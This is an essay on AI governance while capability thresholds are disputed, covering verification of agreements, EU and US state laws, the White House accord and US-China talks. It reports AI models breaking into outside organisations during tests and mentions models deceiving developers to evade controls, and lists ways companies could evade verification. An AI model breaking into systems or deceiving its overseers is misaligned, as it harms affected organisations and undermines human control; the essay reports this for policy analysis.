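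*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into three tasks: finding the chips, checking that known chips are not running large training, and confirming that test results are authentic. Verifying a stop requires only the first two, but verifying a capability limit requires all three, because an authentic result for one model doesn't rule out a more capable one running elsewhere. The paper uses the amount of pretraining computation as a stand-in for danger because the field doesn't understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on danger itself.

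Permitted work also makes forbidden work easier to hide. In Kimpson and colleagues' formula, the amount of computation a company can hide from a power meter grows with the amount it declares. Almost any power use is suspicious if a whole data centre is switched off, but if it may keep serving customers, the inspector has to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Reinforcement learning, which Kimpson and colleagues' recordings did not include, is probably the hardest kind of training to spot, because much of it consists of generating answers, as a model also does for customers.

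*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that models could still improve through better algorithms after a stop on large training, so it adds restrictions on research. These are much harder to check than the stop on training, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on an algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might check compliance, but leaves open which research to restrict.

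A stop also becomes harder to police over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the world's computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a secret project could catch up with the most advanced paused projects faster, leaving less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months.

This is a rough ranking of promises, from the easiest to check to the hardest:

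| Rank | Promise | Best evidence | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A known data centre stays switched off | Power supply | Use an undeclared data centre |
| 2 | Evaluators get the records they request | The evaluators' list of refusals | Keep quiet about records they don't know exist |
| 3 | Known data centres do no large training | Power, network and computing accounts | Disguise training as permitted work |
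| 4 | The tested model is the one customers get | Matching fingerprints from sealed servers | Change the filters or instructions around the model |
| 5 | A base model stays within a perplexity limit | A sealed run on secret text | Submit a deliberately worse base model |
| 6 | Nobody uses a new model for research for 14 days | Fingerprints and usage logs | Relabel research as safety work |
| 7 | Safeguards cover every conversation they should | Server settings and planted test requests | Leave some internal users out |
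| 8 | The company reports every serious incident | Its own logs and those of victims | Fail to look for incidents |
| 9 | No model has a given dangerous capability | Tests with full access | Test carelessly, or hide a better model |
| 10 | Nobody researches better training methods | Interviews and internal documents | Work in small groups on ordinary computers |

The ranking partly reflects current technology. If sealed servers became standard in AI data centres, the promises ranked 4 to 7 would become considerably easier to check. The last two would hardly become easier, because checking them requires judging what a model can do or what a researcher is working on.

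## What can governments require while thresholds are disputed?

Most interim measures so far are voluntary, so a company can drop one it finds too expensive. A law can make them mandatory, but legislators can't order companies to stop at a capability threshold that nobody can identify.

Lawmakers can regulate in three ways while thresholds are disputed. They can use a proxy for danger that is easy to measure, such as the amount of computation in a training run, though the proxy may become less accurate over time. They can require a process, such as testing a model and publishing the results, without deciding which results are acceptable, but a company can follow the process without becoming safer. Or they can let an agency judge each case, in which case the quality of the decisions depends on the agency's officials.

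### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act uses all three methods. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users. The threshold therefore determines only who has to argue first. This suits a disputed threshold because the Commission can correct a mistake in either direction.

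The EU AI Act imposes duties on AI developers without setting a score that their models must stay below. According to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), nearly every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and summarise its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, protect them against attack and report serious incidents.

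A code of practice, published in July 2025 and drafted with help from nearly a thousand stakeholders, gives the details. Companies may show that they comply by following the code or by other means. Those that sign it write their own safety frameworks, set their own risk levels, and report to the Commission on each model. Companies still propose the thresholds, but an authority can now reject their reasoning.

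The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself. It can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

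### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models that summer. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests, after Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, mistakenly gave them real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

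The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. It received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December, or in January if the decision is delayed. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the replies.

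The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far this exemption reaches.

The Commission could point to the Act's requirement that developers of models with systemic risk assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also point out that the Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these tests reached real computers. But that rule seems aimed at planned field trials, and here the models reached the outside world by accident.

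The first answer looks stronger for a model that the company already sells than for an unreleased one, like the model that attacked Hugging Face, because the duties clearly apply to models on sale. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even an unreleased model may fall under the Act. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported.

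Under a broad reading of the exemption, European law would not cover the stage at which the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened, but a very narrow reading could turn every failed laboratory test into a legal matter. The sensible boundary is probably whether a test affected anyone outside the company, which an investigator can establish without measuring the model's capabilities.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

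California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

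Each company, rather than the state, decides in its framework which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and the law then requires the company to follow that framework. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains why within 30 days. A rewrite like the one Anthropic made to its policy in February is therefore lawful, as long as the company explains it.

A company can also write a less demanding document to comply with the law than the one it uses itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own policy. He supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't see how to specify the requirement so that a reluctant company couldn't game it.

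New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this rule, the only one that would have required someone to decide what level of risk is unreasonable.

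Neither state can block a release under these laws. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about ten minutes, so the fines matter less than the publicity.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, mostly covering events that kill or injure people. A break-in that hurts nobody, like the one at Medicare, would count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code is stricter and allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia after recording the Medicare breach internally.

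### What the computation thresholds miss

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below California's threshold, and IT之家, citing a post by Kaplan, reports that many were far below it.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token of text. A model that uses 300 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs

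$$6 \times (3\times10^{11}) \times (2\times10^{13}) = 3.6\times10^{25}$$

operations. If reinforcement learning adds 40%, the total is about 5 × 10^25, which is five times the European threshold and half the Californian one. The table compares this invented model with a larger and a smaller one. It assumes that the developer has more than $500 million in revenue and sells all three in Europe.

| Duty | 2 × 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |
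|---|---|---|---|
| California: cover the model in a published safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| California: publish a report when releasing it | Yes | No | No |
| California: report critical safety incidents | Yes | No | No |
| EU: document the model and summarise its training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: evaluate it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Yes | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Only if the Commission designates it |

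A company becomes a frontier developer in California by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, but the duties in the table apply only to its frontier models. Anthropic could therefore have to report on its largest model but not on a smaller one that was nearly as capable. It publishes system cards anyway, so for now the gap affects only what the state can require. The gap would matter more if a company wanted to publish less.

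The two laws also count computation differently. The European total includes computation used to generate artificial training data, which California's definition doesn't mention. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations to generate examples for the middle model with a large model, the European count would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, while the Californian count would probably stay the same.

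Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective at identifying capable models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years, and a new model with that ability could then fall below even the European presumption's threshold. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

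Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. They argue that a model's risks increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, which the amount of computing power used in training doesn't measure. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, and cover everything the company builds.

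This would close the gap in the table, because the middle and small models come from the same company as the large one, but it could miss a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal combines the two approaches. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would review the criteria at least annually and eventually replace computation with capability. That last step would revive the dispute over capability thresholds, so a backstop like the Commission's power to designate smaller models is probably the better addition for now.

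### What did the American government do about pre-release review?

In the spring of 2026 the White House began to act as though it could veto the release of AI models. Mowshowitz reported in May that officials wanted to see frontier models in advance and had already blocked Anthropic from widening access to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the idea to drug approval, and the president's chief of staff then tried to limit the damage. Mowshowitz thought the veto was probably illegal. Congress had passed no law requiring approval before release.

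In June, Trump ordered officials to set up a review of frontier models before public release, but left participation voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That left the United States with a voluntary scheme and one known case of an informal veto, but no licensing system.

The informal veto let officials act quickly without defining a threshold or proving that Mythos had crossed one. But outsiders couldn't tell which risk had worried them, what evidence would have changed their minds, or whether they would treat another company the same way. A developer that disagreed had no obvious way to appeal.

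### The White House accord

By the autumn, the White House had moved towards what Trump called self-policing. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine summarises:

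1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

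Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting without signing, as did Amazon's founder. The text leaves room for later legislation. The signatories and some officials interpret the accord differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

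The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
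| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of directors to meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The first two are easy to check, because a company has either hired an auditor or it hasn't. The others give companies more discretion. Companies write their own minimum standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the official wording, under which companies only "will aim" to have the board committees meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

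Under the accord, auditors check whether controls work "as intended", which avoids the threshold dispute. If a company intends its monitor to catch half of all break-in attempts and it does, an auditor could report that the control works. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so six auditors could also apply six different standards. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards. They could start by having every auditor publish what each control is supposed to achieve, which would at least let outsiders see which companies had set low targets.

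### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei wants much more than the accord. In June, he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws, such as California's, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. A detailed law written in 2024 could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos Preview had settled the matter, and called for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block releases.

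His November essay extends these powers to training and internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe five principles, which would bind only companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | What the law would require | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train, use internally or release a new frontier model, and disclosure of serious incidents | Which models are at the frontier |
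| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or licensed outsiders, with a power to block training, internal use or release | Whether a model's risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's for independent assessors | Whether the company has granted it |
| Speed limit | A waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model helps to build its successors | Whether the model is much more capable than earlier ones |
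| Pacing | A block on models above set capability levels unless safety has improved to match | Where those levels lie |

Only the last principle needs a capability threshold set in advance. Amodei would let a qualified agency set the threshold levels and proposes none himself. He prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, which is consistent with what Kaplan disclosed about Claude's training.

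Congress could therefore pass the first four without settling the fifth. The second is the most contentious of the four, because an agency that can block a model has to decide what is unacceptable even if the law doesn't define it, though the agency would at least have test results to base that decision on.

### Rival proposals, from a ban to liability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Common Dreams (2026) reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

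The permanent ban depends on a definition that is harder to apply than "significantly help". Models already surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics but make mistakes that a competent office worker would not, so a court would have to decide which abilities count. The temporary pause is easier to defend on this ground because it ends when Congress acts, though it could last for years if Congress does not act.

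The AI Futures Project takes a position between Amodei's and a ban. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposes controlling when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability, starting with American rules. Two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue in a separate essay that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose later. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". A general ceiling would avoid the need to judge each model's dangers, but it would also hold back some harmless models.

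The opposite approach is to rely on liability, under which people harmed by AI sue the company that made it. This needs no threshold in advance, because a court decides after the harm has happened whether the company took reasonable care. Amodei wants to keep liability, even for companies that complied with AI regulation, but he does not think it is enough.

Liability gives AI companies too little incentive to prevent the largest harms. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. It would refuse to pay $5 billion a year for a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the public would gain twice that. Liability works much better for a break-in that costs $10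 million, which any of these companies could pay for.

### Who benefits from the rules?

Critics of Amodei's plan argue that rules for frontier companies protect those companies from competition. In comments reported by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies that can afford large legal teams help write the rules, which newcomers then have to follow.

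California exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of the duties, but the burden relative to revenue is heaviest for companies just above that cutoff. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. Legislators could phase in the duties or have the largest companies pay for a shared testing body. They could do either without agreeing on how dangerous the models are.

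Le Pogam also objects that Amodei, who writes at length about aligning AI, never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. A regulator might favour a politically friendly company, or block a model because it embarrassed the government. Amodei's proposals do include some protection against this. In June he wanted to limit the blocking power to four named risks, with measures against favouritism, and in November he asked for clear procedures. The White House blocked wider access to Mythos in the spring of 2026 without any such limits, which is a good argument for writing them down. A statute could require published reasons, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court.

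Procedures can't supply expertise, though. An agency without staff who can judge a biology test would have to rely on the developer's account of it.

### Should federal law override the states?

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a bill to ban state AI regulation for ten years without passing federal rules in its place. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported Amodei's criticism of the ban as "too blunt". The Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

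Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal, published shortly before Anthropic's in June. It found that OpenAI had specified the override in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would carry out assessments. States would give up their powers at once, before most of the federal system had been built.

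Anthropic's position on overriding state AI laws has shifted. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said any federal override should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters outside the federal law's safety functions, such as child safety. In November, Amodei went further, saying federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have supported was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts the company will keep opposing strong laws, and says this would be easy to test by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

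There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. Developers sell the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for all of them, and following fifty definitions of a frontier model would be expensive. The problem is small so far because New York copied most of California's law. If a third state chose a threshold of 10^25 operations, or one based on research spending, Congress could see which models each rule caught before choosing a national one. A federal ceiling fixed now at 10^26 would prevent that comparison and leave out most of this year's Claude models.

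## Can rival states adopt interim measures?

Neither the United States nor China can require the other's developers to wait 75 days before using a new model or to publish their test results. A measure that covers developers in both countries therefore requires an agreement between governments that distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union reached two such agreements in the 1970s. One set a limit before they could agree on how to measure it, and the other froze their missile forces because they couldn't yet agree on permanent limits.

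### The 150-kiloton limit

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Underground tests continued intensively, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), an account by a participant in the talks that followed. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. From March 1976, it limited the yield (energy released) of underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries could accept this limit, and it kept them from testing very large new warheads, even though 150 kilotons was not a precise boundary between safe and dangerous tests.

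They could not agree on how to check it. Each side estimated the other's yields from the seismic waves that reached distant instruments. The magnitude *m* of an underground explosion depends on its yield *Y*, in kilotons, roughly as

$$m = a + b\log_{10} Y$$

but *a* and *b* vary with the geology. Later studies put them at about 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. A 150-kiloton test therefore had a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk, because hotter rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet test would have calculated about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

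American analysts corrected for the difference but disagreed about the size of the correction. Soviet data on yields and rock would have helped, but the treaty didn't require the two sides to exchange such data until they ratified it, and Washington didn't want to ratify a treaty it couldn't verify. Both governments said they would observe the limit anyway. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken it.

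The United States wanted to measure the size of nuclear explosions with CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it. American officials considered this more accurate than the seismic measurement the Soviet Union preferred, but it requires people at the other side's test site. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* describes the compromise of December 1987, in which each side would measure explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site and could use either method.

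In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that the Nevada test cost $25 million and was held only for this experiment, and quotes an American participant as saying that his side had never seen Soviet yields before. A White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) presented the results as proof that CORRTEX worked and that Moscow should accept it. The verification rules the two countries signed in 1990 allowed each side's method, so neither had to admit that its own was worse.

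The treaty entered into force in December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test. Nearly all the tests it covered had therefore taken place without agreed verification, yet later analyses suggest that the Soviet Union kept to the limit. This is encouraging evidence that rivals can observe a limit while they argue about measurement. But the argument lasted 14 years, and better measurement was probably not the only reason it ended, because the experiment came only after relations had improved under Mikhail Gorbachev.

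### The missile freeze of 1972

The Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze launchers for long-range missiles at roughly the number each country already had or was building, without settling how many missiles were too many. The limits on land were 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, with separate ceilings for submarines. The freeze lasted five years, while the two governments negotiated a permanent treaty. Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to hide its own.

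Washington could accept the unequal numbers because it led in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. The agreement did not count warheads, so both sides could keep adding them. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles, each with three warheads but counted as one launcher. A limit on pretraining loss would have the same weakness, because it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning.

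The fixed term made the freeze easier to sign. When it expired in October 1977, no permanent treaty was ready, but both governments said they would continue to observe the freeze, and neither used the expiry to abandon its limits.

### What is different about AI?

Several conditions that helped these agreements are missing or weaker for AI:

| Condition in the 1970s | Situation with AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
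| Outsiders could count launchers and detect explosions | Outsiders can count large data centres, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |
| Satellites and seismometers worked from outside the country | Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are calculating |
| Governments owned the weapons | Private companies own most of the models |
| New missiles took years to build | Developers release new models within months of each other |

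Copying matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Unlike reopening a missile silo, releasing weights can't be reversed once thousands of people have saved them. Private ownership also makes it harder for a government to promise anything. The White House accord is not enforceable in court, so Trump couldn't guarantee to Beijing that even the accord's six signatories would follow it. A binding American promise would probably need an act of Congress.

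AI is developing so fast that interim agreements need much shorter terms. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow more than 30,000-fold during a five-year freeze on whatever the two sides had chosen to count. A six-month agreement with a renewal date would leave less time for the measure to become useless.

The Joint Verification Experiment would be easier to copy than the treaties. American and Chinese testers could each measure the same open-weight model and compare their scores without revealing secrets. Even allied institutes got scores more than nine points apart when they tried this, so two rivals should expect differences and look for the causes before accusing each other. A major limitation is that no instrument can measure an unreleased model from another country, whereas the 1988 explosions helped each side interpret every other test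 it detected from a distance.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the American team consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States treated them as a national security issue.

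Alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the next talks, with officials exploring an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Both sides worried that such models might reach the wrong hands, including terrorists and criminal gangs (South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026)). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would set up a safety protocol, and that the United States could have this conversation because it was "in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)).

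This shared worry has not led to any published joint limit on access. By July each government was considering limits of its own. Quartz (2026) reported that Washington might restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and that Beijing might restrict foreigners' access to the most capable Chinese ones. Blocking foreign access to a model can keep it from criminals abroad but also from the rival country, so it is hard to tell whether such a limit is a precaution or an attempt to gain an advantage.

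In September the US and China held talks that *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Bessent proposed that the countries alert each other to serious incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping accepted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. They also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to the White House fact sheet in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

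Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

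The alert channel is the most concrete of these results, but it is still mostly a plan. The White House gave no starting date, and nobody has explained which incidents should trigger an alert or what information it should contain, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In mid-November, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

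The two governments could define a reportable incident by its effects. For example, each could promise to warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent run from its territory had broken into a computer in the other country. Neither would have to decide how capable the agent was. Such a warning would be valuable because, according to a text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

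A channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. The first serious test of the AI channel will be whether officials answer calls during a similar dispute.

### What Chinese officials and commentators want

In official statements, China supports dialogue and human control of AI but opposes restrictions aimed at China. At the September summit, Xi said that both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, and that they should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other (The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026)). In Shenzhen he again called for coordination on safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts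 to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Neither report describes him proposing a limit on capabilities or the pace of development.

The two governments don't always describe their agreements in the same way. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. This term matters little, but if the definition of an incident were equally loose, each side could decide that it had nothing to report.

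Xi has also promoted China as the leading supporter of open-source AI. That is hard to reconcile with restricting access, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who uses the model. Beijing may therefore have to choose between its offer to developing countries and a joint effort to keep the most capable models from terrorists.

Chinese commentators suspect American motives. The Global Times saw Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Others argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage (Asia Times, 2026). Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, is more hopeful, arguing in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026)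 that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without official talks.

### Amodei's ladder of agreements

According to ABC News, Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements between the United States and authoritarian governments by how hard they would be to reach. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses was the most feasible, followed by testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body. He thought a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

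| Agreement | Does it need a shared capability threshold? | What else the governments have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons | Not for what governments do themselves, but possibly for what they let users do | Which uses to forbid, and how strong safeguards must be |
| Testing before release | Only if a bad result must stop the release | Which models to test, with which tests, and who sees the results |
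| Speed limit on self-improvement | No, if it is a fixed waiting period | When the wait starts, and how to check what happens inside companies |

A ban on uses is the easiest to sign but may be the hardest to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme for years after joining. Amodei's version would also cover companies that let users make such weapons. For a model behind an interface, a government could meet that duty by requiring classifiers. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the government would have to decide whether the model is capable enough to be dangerous, which would reopen the dispute about thresholds.

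Rival states could begin testing models before release without first agreeing on a threshold. Each government could test its own companies' models and tell the other which methods it used, much as Bessent proposed in November. They would need a shared threshold only if they wanted the same test result to block a release in both countries. Without one, the exchange might still help each side notice a danger it had not tested for, but neither could count on the other to act.

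A speed limit needs less agreement about danger than its place on the ladder suggests. Under a 60-day wait, each country would compare its developers' new models with those developers' earlier ones, so nobody would have to compare an American model with a Chinese one. But the two sides would need evidence about how companies use models internally, which is difficult to check even when a company cooperates. A temporary cap on large training runs would be easier to observe but would restrict less. Governments faced the same trade-off in the missile freeze, and they chose to freeze launchers because satellites could see them.

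### Would restraint give up the American lead?

In January 2026 Amodei himself thought that a slowdown in democratic countries would fail because authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" (quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *The Adolescence of Technology*). Trump still rejects a slowdown. He told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and said it led by one to two years (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins".

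Amodei replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. The size of the loss depends on how soon each side would notice the other cheating. If China secretly ignored an agreed 25% slowdown for six months, the United States would lose a month and a half of its lead. Under a complete halt, it would lose six months, which could be its whole lead on Amodei's lower estimate. If the lead is 12 months, Trump's lowest estimate, China would have to cheat on the 25% slowdown for four years to catch up. The United States could therefore accept more restraint if Trump is right about the lead than if Amodei is.

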